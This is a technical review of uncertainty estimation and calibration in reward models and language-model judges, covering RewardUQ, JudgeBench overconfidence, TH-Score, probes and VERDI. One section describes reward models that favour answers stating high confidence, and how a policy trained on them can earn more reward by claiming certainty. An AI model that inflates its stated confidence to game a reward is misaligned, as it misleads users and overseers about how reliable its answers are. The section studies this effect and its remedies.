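A scalar reward model's confidence depends only on the margin between two scores, so it cannot show why confidence is low. One possible reason is aleatoric uncertainty, where people disagree about which answer is better and more training data would not change that. Another is epistemic uncertainty, where the training data contains few similar answers and a model trained on other data might give a very different margin. Several research groups have added an estimate of epistemic uncertainty to reward models, and *RewardUQ* (2026), from ETH Zurich, compares four ways of doing so.

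### Intervals around a reward

Each method produces a reward $r$ and an uncertainty $u$ for an answer, which give an interval from $r - \beta u$ to $r + \beta u$, where the researchers choose $\beta$.

The MLP head ensemble leaves the language model unchanged and trains 20 small neural networks on its last hidden state. The reward is the average of their scores, and the uncertainty is their standard deviation. The LoRA ensemble works the same way with eight sets of adapters, which are small trainable additions to the weights throughout the model.

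The dropout method uses direct preference optimisation (DPO) instead of a score head. DPO trains a language model on preference pairs, and an answer's reward is implicit in how much more probable training has made it. Randomly switching off parts of the last hidden state 20 times gives 20 slightly different rewards.

The Bayesian linear head is a single linear layer on an unchanged language model. It treats its weights as uncertain and computes the uncertainty $u = \sqrt{z^\top H^{-1} z}$, where $z$ is the hidden state for the answer and the matrix $H$ records how the hidden states of the two answers differed in each training pair. The uncertainty is large if $z$ points in a direction along which those hidden states differed little.

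Adding a constant to all of a model's scores changes no preference, but when the constant differs between the heads of an ensemble, it can make the ensemble's uncertainty look much too high. Suppose one head scores two answers at 2 and 1, and another scores them at 12 and 11. The margins are identical, but the standard deviation for each answer is about 7. *RewardUQ* counters this with a training penalty that keeps rewards near zero.

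### Calibration of the bounds

The intervals of two answers give an upper and a lower bound on the probability that A is preferred to B:

$$\overline{p} = \sigma(\overline{r}_A - \underline{r}_B), \qquad \underline{p} = \sigma(\underline{r}_A - \overline{r}_B).$$

If response A scores 2.1 ± 0.3 and response B scores 0.9 ± 0.4, the margin of 1.2 gives a 77% probability that A is preferred, with bounds of 62% and 87%.

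A lower bound is wrong only if the true probability falls below it. *RewardUQ* therefore puts the lower bounds into bins and computes a one-sided version of ECE:

$$\sum_b \frac{n_b}{n}\,\max\bigl(\underline{p}_b - f_b,\ 0\bigr),$$

where $\underline{p}_b$ is the bin's average lower bound and $f_b$ is how often the first answer really was the preferred one. A bin with an average lower bound of 0.62 adds an error of 0.04 if $f_b$ is 0.58, and nothing if $f_b$ is 0.70. Upper bounds work the same way in reverse.

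The evaluation includes every pair in both orders. Benchmarks list the better answer first, so without the reversed copies $f_b$ would be 100% in every bin. With them, the errors for the upper and lower bounds are equal, and their shared value is the expected bound calibration error (EBCE). The ordinary ECE still compares confidence with accuracy when both orders are included.

EBCE does not penalise width. A model whose bounds are always 0% and 100% has an EBCE of zero, although its intervals are useless.

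### How the methods are ranked

To reward narrow intervals, *RewardUQ* calls a decision confident if the reward intervals of the two answers don't overlap. Let $a$ be the accuracy, $t$ the share of all pairs that are confident and right, and $f$ the share that are confident and wrong. The ranking score is

$$\frac{t}{a + \alpha(1-a)} - \frac{f}{(1-a) + \alpha a},$$

with $\alpha = 0.2$. At $\alpha = 0$ the score ignores accuracy and only compares how often the model is confident when right and when wrong. At $\alpha = 1$ it is simply $t - f$.

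Removing an informative uncertainty estimate can raise the score. For example, a model with 80% accuracy that is confident in half of its correct decisions and a fifth of its errors has $t = 0.40$ and $f = 0.04$, which gives a score of 0.37. Shrinking every interval to zero makes all decisions confident, so $t = 0.80$, $f = 0.20$ and the score rises to 0.40.

A calibration filter limits this problem. The researchers chose training settings by first excluding those with ECE above 0.05 or EBCE above 0.01 on validation data, then ranking the rest by score. But the ranking also depends on $\beta$, which they set to 2 for the MLP ensemble and the dropout method and 0.5 for the Bayesian head. A different $\beta$ would change which decisions count as confident.

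### Model size and initialisation

The researchers started from two families of models. Qwen3 models are general language models with 0.6 to 32 billion parameters. Skywork-Reward-V2 models, with 0.6 to 8 billion, are Qwen3 models that their developers had already trained as reward models on about 26 million preference pairs. The researchers used each method to train models on three preference datasets: UltraFeedback (62,000 pairs), Skywork (77,000) and the mixture for the Tulu 3 8B model (273,000). They tested all the trained models on RewardBench. The LoRA ensemble and the dropout method need more computation, so they ran these only on models of up to 4 billion parameters.

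The Bayesian linear head had the highest ranking score in most settings but fell behind the MLP ensemble after training on UltraFeedback. The starting model mattered more than the choice of method. The Bayesian head and the MLP ensemble both leave the language model unchanged, so they can only use what its hidden states already contain. They did much better starting from Skywork than from plain Qwen3, where they fell behind the two methods that train the whole network. Most earlier work on uncertainty in reward models started from general language models.

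Larger models scored higher, but with diminishing returns, which *RewardUQ* attributes to overconfidence. It bases this on the finding that confident errors decreased more slowly than confident correct decisions increased. That finding alone does not show miscalibration, because a calibrated model also makes some confident errors.

Calibration varied less. ECE was mostly below 0.10 and EBCE below 0.04 across methods, datasets and sizes. One exception was the MLP ensemble on the 32-billion-parameter Qwen3. The ensemble's EBCE rose sharply, possibly because of overfitting. Two Qwen3 models were examined more closely. The 0.6-billion-parameter model gave probabilities clustered around 50%, and the few predictions it made with more certainty were slightly overconfident. An ECE of 0.10 is still large for an operator who accepts decisions above 90% confidence.

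### Grades instead of a single score

Another approach is to make the reward model output a probability for each grade on a fixed scale. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) does this with Qwen2.5 models, using the probabilities they assign to the digits 1 to 9 as the next token. The reward is the average grade, weighted by probability. Training on preference pairs maximises the probability that a grade drawn for the better answer is higher than one drawn for the worse answer:

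$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \sum_{i=1}^{9} p_A(i) \sum_{j<i} p_B(j).$$

A second version also labels each answer's absolute quality as bad (grades 1 to 3), normal (4 to 6) or good (7 to 9). Training moves each answer's probability towards the grades for its label.

On RewardBench, the paper gives these results for the 32-billion-parameter models:

| Model | Accuracy in the calibration test | ECE |
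|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B (baseline) | 69.56% | 26.72% |
| Trained on preferences | 81.04% | 10.62% |
| Trained on preferences and quality labels | 90.90% | 5.18% |

These ECE values are not comparable with those from *RewardUQ* because they come from grouped grades rather than pairwise decisions. The calculation adds up the probabilities within the bad, normal and good groups and compares the result with quality labels that GPT-4o and people had verified. Suppose a model gives an answer probabilities of 0.10, 0.25, 0.30, 0.25 and 0.10 for the grades 5 to 9. Its confidence that the answer is "good" is 0.65. If another answer has the same probabilities, the model is 65% confident that each is "good" but has no preference between them.

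The accuracies confirm that the two tests differ. In the ordinary pairwise test on RewardBench, the version trained only on preferences was right more often (91.3%) than the version with quality labels (88.9%), the reverse of the order in the table. The quality labels used in training also came largely from GPT-4o, so the version trained with them had an advantage in learning the test's boundary between normal and good.

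Higher accuracy may explain most of the drop in ECE. If the models were overconfident at every confidence level, average confidence would equal accuracy plus ECE, which is 96.3% for the baseline and 96.1% for the version with quality labels. On that assumption, training with quality labels raised accuracy but barely changed average confidence. Calibration still improved, but this doesn't show that the model learned to be less confident when it is wrong.

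The paper leaves RewardBench out of one of its overall averages because benchmark material is known to have leaked into training data. The same concern applies to the advantage of Skywork models in *RewardUQ*, which is also based on RewardBench.

### Unfamiliar prompts and unfamiliar answers

A reward model in use will be given text unlike its training data. LeVine, Pikus and colleagues (2023) ran an early test of this at Scale AI, in *A Baseline Analysis of Reward Models' Ability To Accurately Analyze Foundation Models*. They used a small reward model, built on the DeBERTa language model by the OpenAssistant project, to compare summaries of English texts. They then translated the prompts, the answers or both into French, Spanish and German, and averaged the results across the three languages.

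| Prompts | Answers | Accuracy | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | English | 72.3% | 14.5% |
| Translated | English | 70.3% | 10.8% |
| English | Translated | 65.7% | 20.0% |
| Translated | Translated | 64.4% | 19.8% |

Unfamiliar prompts reduced accuracy slightly and improved calibration. Unfamiliar answers reduced accuracy more and worsened calibration. Translating the answers lowered accuracy by 6.6 points, but average confidence fell by only about 1 point if the ECE was entirely due to overconfidence. Unfamiliar prompts probably have less effect than unfamiliar answers because both answers share the prompt, so its effect on their scores partly cancels in the margin.

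LeVine and colleagues also inserted, deleted or replaced words at random, which let them vary the size of the shift. With a few changes to the answers, accuracy fell faster than confidence, so the model became more overconfident. With many changes, the fall in confidence caught up with the fall in accuracy, and ECE dropped below its value on normal text. This low ECE doesn't show that the model was a good evaluator, since random guesses with 50% confidence have an ECE of zero. After that many changes, the answers were close to nonsense, and it was unclear whether the original preference labels still applied.

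LeVine and colleagues used the energy score, $-\log(e^{s_A} + e^{s_B})$, to detect unfamiliar text. The score is high when both answers have low rewards. It distinguished English pairs from pairs with translated answers (AUROC 0.73) and from pairs with translated prompts (AUROC 0.63). Adding a constant to both rewards changes this score but not the margin, so a prompt that lowers both rewards can look unfamiliar even when it isn't. The study covers one older model and one dataset, and its results may not hold for current reward models.

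### Answers that state high confidence

A single line of text can distort a reward. In *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, Leng, Huang and colleagues (2025) took pairs from RewardBench, added an instruction to state a confidence from 0 to 10, and appended random numbers to the answers. High values were between 7 and 10, and low values were between 0 and 3. In some comparisons, the two answers differed only in the number.

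The table shows percentages calculated from the paper's counts for ArmoRM, a widely used reward model, and for a Llama-3-8B reward model before and after retraining.

| | ArmoRM | Llama-3-8B, before | Llama-3-8B, after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Better answer wins, no stated confidence | 92% | 83% | 82% |
| Better answer wins, with low stated confidence against high | 41% | 48% | 69% |
| High confidence wins, both copies of the better answer | 97% | 97% | 64% |
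| High confidence wins, both copies of the worse answer | 87% | 94% | 38% |

ArmoRM nearly always preferred the copy with the higher number, whether the answer was good or bad. When the worse answer had the higher number, ArmoRM's accuracy fell from 92% to 41%. Tulu-2-DPO-7B had a milder form of the same bias, choosing the copy with the higher number about 60% of the time.

A language model trained on such rewards can earn more by claiming to be certain. Leng and colleagues tested two remedies within proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a common RLHF algorithm. PPO-M changes the reward model. It fine-tunes an existing one on two copies of each answer in a pair, one stating high confidence and one stating low confidence, with the loss

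$$-\log\sigma\bigl(R_{\text{better, high}} - R_{\text{better, low}}\bigr) - \log\sigma\bigl(R_{\text{worse, low}} - R_{\text{worse, high}}\bigr),$$

so that a high number raises the reward of the better answer and lowers the reward of the worse one. This needs no new labels, but it treats "better of the two" as if it meant "correct". If both answers are wrong, the loss still favours high confidence for one of them.

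PPO-C leaves the reward model alone and changes how training uses its score. It removes the stated confidence from the answer, scores the rest as $\hat r$, and compares this with a running average $\Delta$ of past rewards. With the stated confidence $s$ rescaled to lie between 0 and 1, the final reward is

$$r = \hat r + 2\,(\hat r - \Delta)(s - 0.5).$$

If the average is 1.0, an answer that scores 1.5 gets a reward of 1.9 when the stated confidence $s$ is 0.9, and 1.2 when it is 0.2. An answer that scores 0.5 gets 0.1 when $s$ is 0.9, and 0.8 when it is 0.2. The reward is linear in $s$, so stating 0 or 1 always earns the most. Unlike the Brier score, this formula gives no incentive to state 70% when 70% is accurate.

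Both methods still reduced overconfidence. On CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test, Llama3-8B had an ECE of 17.3% after ordinary PPO when it answered without reasoning first. PPO-M reduced this to 12.1% and PPO-C to 4.6%, with accuracy around 77% throughout. Adding requests for stated confidence to the training prompts while keeping the original reward model raised ECE to 22.2%, which supports the claim that the reward model's bias is part of the cause. AUROC was 0.58 with ordinary PPO, 0.56 with PPO-M and 0.58 with PPO-C, so stated confidence came closer to overall accuracy without getting better at separating right answers from wrong ones.

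These ECE values describe the language model's statements about its own answers. Leng and colleagues call the retrained reward model "calibrated" but did not measure whether its margins match its accuracy.

### What small margins mean

A scalar reward model almost never produces a tie, so two equally good answers usually get slightly different scores and one is treated as better. A margin of 0.1 corresponds to a confidence of 52.5%, so even a perfectly calibrated model is wrong on 47.5% of such pairs. Training on pairs with a clear winner does little to make the model score equally good answers equally. Rounding errors from quantisation can also flip a decision most easily when the margin is small.

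Some training algorithms magnify these differences. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) commonly divides rewards by their standard deviation among the answers to one prompt. Four answers with scores of 1.00, 1.01, 1.02 and 1.03 then get rescaled rewards from about −1.3 to +1.3, the same as if the scores were 1, 2, 3 and 4. The language model is therefore trained on noise if that is all the original differences were.

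Rounding the scores would create ties but discard information. When *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* replaced the weighted average with the single most probable grade, performance fell by 8.7% to 17.5%, mainly because too many answers tied. Small differences in the averages were therefore informative across many pairs, even if any one difference is weak evidence. The overlapping intervals in *RewardUQ* are a less drastic option because they mark a comparison as undecided without changing the scores.

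### Sending doubtful pairs to a strong judge

A small margin does not always justify consulting a stronger model, because a better judge cannot find the right answer if people are evenly split between the two. Xu and colleagues therefore base their router on epistemic uncertainty. They also use a pairwise reward model to estimate the margin directly, because preference data determine individual scores only up to a constant for each prompt.

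The method, a spectral-normalised Gaussian process, needs only one model and one pass per pair. A final layer turns the hidden state into features $\phi$ and a raw margin $g$. The uncertainty and the final margin are

$$u = \sqrt{1 + \lambda\,\phi^\top \Sigma\,\phi}, \qquad m = \frac{g}{u},$$

where $\lambda$ is a scaling factor and the matrix $\Sigma$, computed after training, is small in directions that the training pairs covered well. A raw margin of 2 gives 88% confidence on familiar text with $u = 1$, but 73% if $u = 2$. Unfamiliar pairs therefore lose confidence even before any routing.

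On both RewardBench and RM-Bench, accuracy fell as the uncertainty $u$ rose, and $u$ was higher on average than on the preference data used for training. For RLHF, the system samples several answers to a prompt and rates each one by its average margin over the others, so some margins can come from the reward model and others from the judge, DeepSeek-R1. With the same number of calls to the judge, routing by uncertainty produced better language models than random routing, and it also did better on the benchmarks.

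The system treats the judge as reliable and assigns all its verdicts the same high confidence. On pairs like those in the hard part of RM-Bench, up to about a fifth of DeepSeek-R1's verdicts would be wrong but still enter training with high confidence.

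## Language-model judges: overconfidence on JudgeBench

Xu and colleagues' router trusts every verdict from a strong judge, which is safe only if such judges are right about as often as their confidence implies. Tian, Han and colleagues (2026) tested this for 14 language models in *Overconfidence in LLM-as-a-Judge* and found that most were far too confident. They used JudgeBench, which has 350 pairs of answers to questions on knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and programming. One answer in each pair is objectively correct and the other contains a subtle mistake, so a judge gains little from recognising good style.

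### Fourteen judges and three kinds of confidence

Tian and colleagues used all three sources of confidence: a percentage stated with the verdict, agreement across ten runs and, for some models, the probability of the verdict token. The table shows results for nine of the judges. Its accuracy figures come from the runs in which the judges were asked for a percentage.

| Judge | Accuracy | ECE, stated percentage | ECE, ten runs | ECE, token probability |
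|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B-A22B | 77.4% | 11.8% | 13.0% | – |
| DeepSeek-R1-0528 | 76.9% | 12.1% | 7.2% | 6.8% |
| o3-mini | 74.3% | 16.0% | 18.5% | – |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 64.3% | 18.0% | 34.5% | – |
| GPT-4.1 | 63.1% | 26.4% | 34.9% | 34.5% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 55.7% | 32.7% | 42.3% | 42.6% |
| GPT-4o | 49.7% | 39.3% | 47.1% | 45.1% |
| GPT-4.1-nano | 26.9% | 57.0% | 67.4% | 66.1% |
| Mistral-Nemo | 20.3% | 74.2% | 68.9% | 64.6% |

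The method of measuring confidence matters a great deal for some judges. Claude Sonnet 4 was equally accurate whether Tian and colleagues asked it for a percentage or counted agreement across ten runs, but its ECE was nearly twice as high with agreement, because it repeated the same mistakes in almost every run. If all of the calibration error is overconfidence, its average confidence was about 82% when it stated a percentage and 99% when measured by agreement.

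The five existing measures in the study were ECE, the maximum calibration error, the Brier score, the NLL and the adaptive calibration error, a version of ECE whose bins hold equal numbers of decisions. Using the adaptive version hardly changed the results. The maximum calibration error was less useful. It was 70% for DeepSeek-R1 with ten runs, even though that judge had the lowest ECE in that test, probably because one bin held very few decisions. Claude Sonnet 4's NLL rose from 0.69 with a stated percentage to 6.12 with ten runs. A wrong verdict on which all ten runs agree makes the NLL infinite, so the published figure depends on the cap the software applied.

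### Accuracy below chance

A judge that picks at random between two answers is right about half the time. GPT-4.1-nano was right on 27% of pairs and Mistral-Nemo on 20%, which is much too low to be chance over 350 pairs. Tian and colleagues do not explain these results. They may have counted a verdict as correct only if the judge chose the right answer in both presentation orders. Scoring unusable output as wrong could also have lowered the results.

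Counting a judge as correct only if it is right in both orders would inflate the ECE. A judge that guesses at random and reports 50% confidence would be right in both orders only 25% of the time, so its ECE would be 25% even though it is calibrated on single verdicts. The inflation would be greatest for the weakest judges, which change their verdicts most often when the order changes. The evidence of overconfidence is more reliable for stronger judges such as DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3-235B, which both had an ECE of about 12% with accuracy well above chance.

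### What the comparison by size shows

Accuracy fell from 63% for GPT-4.1 to 56% for GPT-4.1 mini and 27% for GPT-4.1 nano, while ECE rose from 26% to 33% and 57%. If every gap between confidence and accuracy was overconfidence, the models' average stated confidence was roughly 90%, 88% and 84%. ECE therefore rose because accuracy fell much more than confidence did.

This says little about compression. The mini and nano versions are separate products that may differ from GPT-4.1 in training data and method as well as size, whereas a quantised model starts from the same weights as the original. Nor does the pattern hold across model families, since o3-mini, a small reasoning model, was more accurate and better calibrated than GPT-4.1. (Two judges distilled from DeepSeek-R1 were also in the study, and they bear on distillation more than on size.)

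Newer results on size are mixed too. *ConfidenceBench* (2026) tested 15 models' stated confidence in their own answers to 200 questions and found that larger models were generally better calibrated. *To Jev or Not to Jev* (Subramanian, 2026) found that the larger version of a judge called Kev was worse calibrated, with an ECE of 9.8% at 9 billion parameters and 5.8% at 4 billion.

### TH-Score

An operator who filters data with a judge mainly cares about the two ends of the confidence scale. Very confident verdicts go straight through, very doubtful ones are thrown away, and everything else may get a second look. Tian and colleagues therefore designed a measure, TH-Score, that uses only verdicts with confidence above $100\%-\epsilon$ or below $\epsilon$, with $\epsilon$ normally set to 10%:

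$$\text{TH-Score} = \bigl(e^{\,a_\epsilon-0.5}-1\bigr)\times p_\epsilon,$$

where $a_\epsilon$ is the accuracy of the verdicts in those two ranges and $p_\epsilon$ is the percentage of all verdicts that fall there. The score is zero at 50% accuracy and negative below it. GPT-4.1 had 38% of its verdicts in these ranges and 83.5% of them were right, so the formula gives $(e^{0.335}-1)\times 38 = 15.1$. The published score is 7.55. Other published scores are also about half of what the formula gives, which does not affect the ranking, but two of the paper's tables disagree on which of DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3-235B has 17.52 and which has 14.59.

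Unlike ECE, TH-Score reflects how many verdicts an operator can act on without review. A judge that always reports its overall accuracy of 75% has an ECE of zero, but its TH-Score is also zero because no verdict passes the 90% threshold. TH-Score also penalizes a judge like Mistral-Nemo, which put 89% of its verdicts in the extreme ranges, got only 20% of those right, and has a published score of −11.64.

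The choice of $\epsilon$ strongly affects the score, because judges tend to state a few round numbers. With $\epsilon$ at 5%, only 1% of GPT-4.1's verdicts were in range, and it scored 0.37. At 15%, 74% were in range, with an accuracy of 69%, and it scored 7.88.

TH-Score can be high for a judge that is badly calibrated in the middle of the confidence range. For example, three judges could make the same 1,000 decisions, with 95% accuracy on 600 of them and 60% on the other 400, and differ only in their confidence on those 400.

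| Confidence on the 600 | Confidence on the 400 | ECE | TH-Score (from the formula) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 60% | 0 | 34.1 |
| 95% | 89% | 11.6% | 34.1 |
| 95% | 95% | 14.0% | 36.3 |

The second judge is overconfident by 29 points on 400 decisions but has the same score as the first. The third judge has the worst calibration and the best score. It reports 95% confidence every time, which puts all its verdicts in the range the formula counts. This raises its score more than the lower accuracy in that range reduces it. The formula doesn't compare confidence with accuracy, so it measures how much a judge can usefully filter at a chosen threshold, not how well calibrated the judge is.

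The lower range is empty when confidence comes from token probabilities or majority votes, because confidence in a two-way verdict then never falls below 50%. When judges state their confidence as a percentage, a calibrated judge would be wrong on almost all verdicts below 10%, and the formula as printed would penalise it for that.

### Combining several judges

As a remedy, Tian and colleagues propose having another language model, the fuser, make the final decision. It receives the question, both answers, and the verdict, confidence and explanation from each of several judges. They prompt it to give more weight to the quality of the explanations than to the confidence scores.

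With Qwen3-235B as the fuser, accuracy was 86.3% and the ECE was 6.4%, compared with 77.4% and 11.8% when the same model judged alone. A simple majority vote of the judges reached 80.0% accuracy and an ECE of 10.8%, and the best voting method reached 81.7% and 8.5%. So roughly half of the accuracy gain came from having several judges. The fuser's verdict differed from the majority vote on 46 pairs and was right on 34 of them.

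Other fusers did much worse. GPT-4o disagreed with the majority on 118 pairs and was wrong on 112 of them, so its accuracy was 49.7%, the same as when it judged alone. DeepSeek-R1's accuracy fell from 76.9% to 68.6%, and its ECE rose to 21.4%. Mistral-Nemo gained the most, from 20.3% to 67.4%, but was still less accurate than a majority vote, which needs no fuser.

The judges' confidence seems to have contributed little to this approach, although the paper calls it confidence-driven. Weighting each vote by confidence gave exactly the same accuracy as counting votes equally. The fuser's advantage more likely came from the explanations.

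### Token probabilities that are saturated or inverted

*VERDI* (Qi, Dantsev and Sun, 2026) found judges whose token probabilities were no lower for errors than for correct verdicts, which makes overconfidence harder to correct. These judges checked a claim against a source text and answered yes or no. The claims came from SummEval (whether a news summary is consistent with its article) and FEVER (whether a Wikipedia passage supports a statement).

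| Judge | AUROC on SummEval | AUROC on FEVER |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 0.37 | 0.49 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 0.42 | 0.42 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 0.33 | 0.48 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 0.37 | 0.52 |

At an AUROC of 0.33, an error has higher confidence than a correct verdict about two times in three. Sending the least confident verdicts to a person would then be worse than sending verdicts chosen at random. The inversion is clear on SummEval and strongest for the largest Qwen model. The FEVER values of 0.48 and 0.49 are too close to 0.5 to call inverted.

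Temperature scaling cannot fix this inversion because it keeps the order of the confidence values. Reversing the order would help on SummEval but not everywhere. On some of the checks that Qi and colleagues run in production at Indeed, a recruitment company, GPT-4.1-mini's token probabilities worked well, with an AUROC of 0.91 for detecting whether a text contained claims about a candidate. Qi and colleagues do not identify a cause for the inversion. Their method uses contradictions between the judge's written reasoning and its verdict instead of token probabilities.

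GPT-4.1-mini's confidence was also saturated. It wrote its analysis and verdict in named JSON fields, and at least 99.4% of its verdict tokens on the public benchmarks had a probability above 0.999. An operator therefore can't use its confidence to decide which verdicts to check.

### How the output format can cause saturation

A format that places the analysis before the verdict puts a judge in the same position as one that reasons at length. *Cherry-pick Override* (2026) describes the verdict token in such a format as a transcription of a commitment the judge has already made in prose. The probability that the judge chooses A for input $x$ depends on all the analyses $z$ it could have written:

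$$P(A\mid x) = \sum_z P(z\mid x)\,P(A\mid x,z).$$

The token probability measures only how likely the verdict is given the one analysis that the judge wrote. Suppose 70% of its possible analyses favour A and 30% favour B, and each leads to the matching verdict with probability 0.999. The judge chooses A about 70% of the time, but the token probability of its chosen verdict is 0.999 in almost every run, whether it chooses A or B.

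Asking for a single letter does not always solve this. In *Cherry-pick Override*, the main alternatives to the chosen letter were punctuation and word fragments, and the other verdict letters had probabilities below one in 20 billion. Another option is to compare the logits of the two verdict tokens at the first position, before the judge has written anything. *The First Token Is Not the Verdict* (2026) calls this a forced read because it picks a verdict even if the judge would have started with another word. The judge might also reach a different verdict after reasoning. Giving up structured output can also leave some verdicts unreadable. In *Pinned and Still Unstable* (2026), software could not read about 24% of free-form verdicts, compared with almost none when the output had to follow a fixed structure.

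Format probably doesn't explain all of the overconfidence. In the prompts that Tian and colleagues print for the other two methods, the judge must give its verdict before its explanation. If their token-probability runs used the same order, GPT-4.1 chose before writing any analysis, yet its accuracy of 63.4% and ECE of 34.5% imply an average confidence of up to 98%.

Training is another possible explanation. Xie, Liu and Yao (2026), in *Know When You're Wrong*, argue that reinforcement learning keeps raising the probability of any output whose reward is even slightly above average, until that probability is close to 1. They argue that imitating examples instead trains a model to match how often each answer occurs. When they fine-tuned Qwen3-4B in both ways, its confidence became less reliable with reinforcement learning and more reliable with imitation. Their tests covered question answering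 and self-evaluation, and the original model's AUROC was 0.81, so training may explain saturation but not the inversion in Qwen3.5 judges.

### Judges released in 2026

Token probabilities are also becoming harder to get. Hsiao (2026), in *Rethinking Verbalized Confidence for LLM-as-a-Judge*, found that Google's Gemini stopped returning them with version 3.0, Anthropic's Claude never returned them, and GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 return them only in some configurations. Most evidence on recent commercial judges therefore concerns stated confidence.

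Hsiao had ten commercial models check whether texts were faithful to their sources. GPT-4o had a calibration error of 8.0% and an accuracy of 81% on this task, compared with 39.3% and 50% on JudgeBench. The same judge can look well or badly calibrated depending on how hard the material is. Newer models were not consistently better calibrated. GPT-5.4, for example, had a calibration error of 12.7%.

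For judges from the second half of 2026, Subramanian gives accuracy on JudgeBench and an ECE pooled over several sets of answer pairs. The table includes Jev 1.14, a "decision model" that returns a probability for each permitted answer without writing text.

| Judge | Accuracy on JudgeBench | Pooled ECE |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 70.1% | 5.6% |
| GPT-5.6, no reasoning | 84.4% | 7.5% |
| GPT-5.6, with reasoning | 93.1% | 3.8% |
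| Claude Opus 5.5, with reasoning | 94.7% | 8.7% |
| Jev 1.14 | 82.3% | 1.9% |

These errors are much smaller than those Tian and colleagues measured, but the pool includes easier material than JudgeBench, and the two reasoning judges were tested on fewer sets than the others. Opus, the most accurate judge, had the highest ECE in the table at 8.7 points, and part of that may be underconfidence. If its pool was JudgeBench and LLMBar, a test of instruction following, Opus was right on about 93% of pairs, so overconfidence could account for at most about 7 of the 8.7 points.

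Li, Miao and colleagues (2026) report in *JEV-as-a-Judge* that between 25% and 41% of GPT-6 Astra's errors on answer pairs had a confidence of at least 90%, compared with 12% to 21% for an earlier version of Jev. GPT-6 did not necessarily make more confident errors in total. It was wrong on about 24 JudgeBench pairs and Jev on about 75, so these shares would give at most ten confident errors for GPT-6 and at least nine for Jev.

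Li and colleagues also tested judges on long free text without a reference to check it against. Every language-model judge in that test performed close to chance but was still confident.

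## Obtaining better confidence from a judge, and whether the correction carries over

An operator whose judge is overconfident can correct the judge's confidence scores or look for a better signal of confidence. Researchers have looked for such a signal in the judge's hidden states and in its written reasoning. All of these methods learn from verdicts already marked right or wrong. Operators seldom have many of those for their exact task, so it matters whether a correction learned on one task works on another.

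### Reading confidence from the hidden states

Radharapu and colleagues used a linear probe, a very small model that estimates something from another model's hidden states. The judge reasons and gives its verdict as usual. The probe then takes the hidden state $h$ at the last token, from one of the network's middle layers, and computes

$$c = w^\top h + b,$$

limited to the range from 0 to 1. Training adjusts only $w$ and $b$, to minimise the Brier score over labelled verdicts. Each probe learned from 4,000 comparisons, half with objectively correct answers and half with human preferences. The prompt also told the judges to mention any doubts while reasoning, so a probe could pick up hedging in the text as well as anything the judge left unwritten.

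The main measure in the study was the Kuiper statistic, which needs no bins. It sorts the decisions by confidence, keeps a running total of the differences between outcome $y$ and confidence $c$, and takes the distance between the highest and lowest points of that total:

$$C_k = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{k} c_j\,(y_j - c_j), \qquad \text{Kuiper} = \max_k C_k - \min_k C_k,$$

with $C_0 = 0$. The factor $c_j$ gives confident decisions more weight. Suppose half of a judge's decisions have confidence 0.6 and 70% of them are right, while the other half have confidence 0.9 and 80% of them are right. The total rises by $0.5 \times 0.6 \times 0.1 = 0.03$ and then falls by $0.5 \times 0.9 \times 0.1 = 0.045$, so the Kuiper statistic is 0.045. The ECE is 0.10.

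The table gives the ECE for two of the eight judges. The first two rows use the same kinds of comparison as the training data.

| Test | Llama 70B: stated percentage | Llama 70B: ten runs | Llama 70B: probe | Qwen 32B: stated percentage | Qwen 32B: ten runs | Qwen 32B: probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Objective answers | 13.1% | 20.2% | 2.5% | 10.8% | 13.7% | 2.8% |
| Human preferences | 12.1% | 22.3% | 4.7% | 19.4% | 6.5% | 7.7% |
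| JudgeBench | 14.5% | 22.4% | 7.7% | 10.7% | 19.8% | 5.9% |
| RewardBench | 4.5% | 4.1% | 6.7% | 2.7% | 3.5% | 10.6% |

The probe kept much of its advantage on JudgeBench but lost it on RewardBench, where the judges' stated percentages had a lower ECE for all eight judges. Judges are right far more often on RewardBench, so their usually high percentages are close to their actual accuracy there, while the probe still gives lower confidence. Training the probe with cross-entropy instead of the Brier score reversed the pattern for Llama 70B, with a much higher ECE on JudgeBench and a lower one on RewardBench.

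The JudgeBench result is less impressive than it looks because Llama 70B was about as accurate there (64%) as on comparisons like those in the training data (roughly 65%). A constant confidence of 65% would have had an ECE of only a point or two on JudgeBench, lower than the probe's. On RewardBench, where the judge was right on 89% of pairs, the same constant would have been about 24 points too low. The probe was off by only 7 points, so its confidence did reflect that the material was easier.

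Within JudgeBench, the probe was barely better than stated percentages at telling right verdicts from wrong ones. For Llama 70B, both had an AUROC of 0.58. For Qwen 32B, the probe had an AUROC of 0.71, compared with 0.69 for the stated percentage. The probe mostly corrected the overall level of confidence.

The probe needs one run of the judge and one weighted sum, about a tenth of the computation of running the judge ten times. But it requires access to hidden states, which rules out most commercial judges, and Radharapu and colleagues warn that a fine-tuned judge may need a new probe. Quantisation also changes hidden states, and the researchers did not test whether a probe trained on the original judge still works on a compressed copy.

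### Looking for contradictions in the reasoning

VERDI, the method of Qi and colleagues, uses only the judge's text, so it also works with commercial judges whose token probabilities are missing, saturated or inverted. The prompt makes the judge list the claims in a text, check each one against a source document and then give a verdict. Software computes three signals from the analysis:

- Step-verdict alignment is the share of reasoning steps whose conclusion agrees with the final verdict.
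- Claim-level margin is the share of claims on the majority side, so it is 1 if all claims come out the same way and 0.5 if they split evenly.
- The evidence grounding score is the share of quoted text that really appears in the source, with longer quotations counting for more.

A logistic regression combines these with four surface features: the length of the analysis and how many hedging words, negations and quotations it contains. It outputs the probability that the verdict is right.

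Suppose a judge checks three claims about a job candidate against a CV. It finds two supported and one invented, and correctly answers "no", because one invented claim is enough to fail the text. Only one of the three steps agrees with the verdict, so the alignment is 0.33 and the margin is 0.67. (Qi and colleagues print an alignment of 0.67 for a similar example, which does not follow from their definition.) Many correct "no" verdicts therefore have a low alignment, so a low alignment does not always indicate a contradiction.

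The table shows the resulting AUROC on three sets of claims. SciFact, the third, contains scientific claims paired with biomedical abstracts.

| Judge | SummEval | FEVER | SciFact |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | 0.72 | 0.74 | 0.91 |
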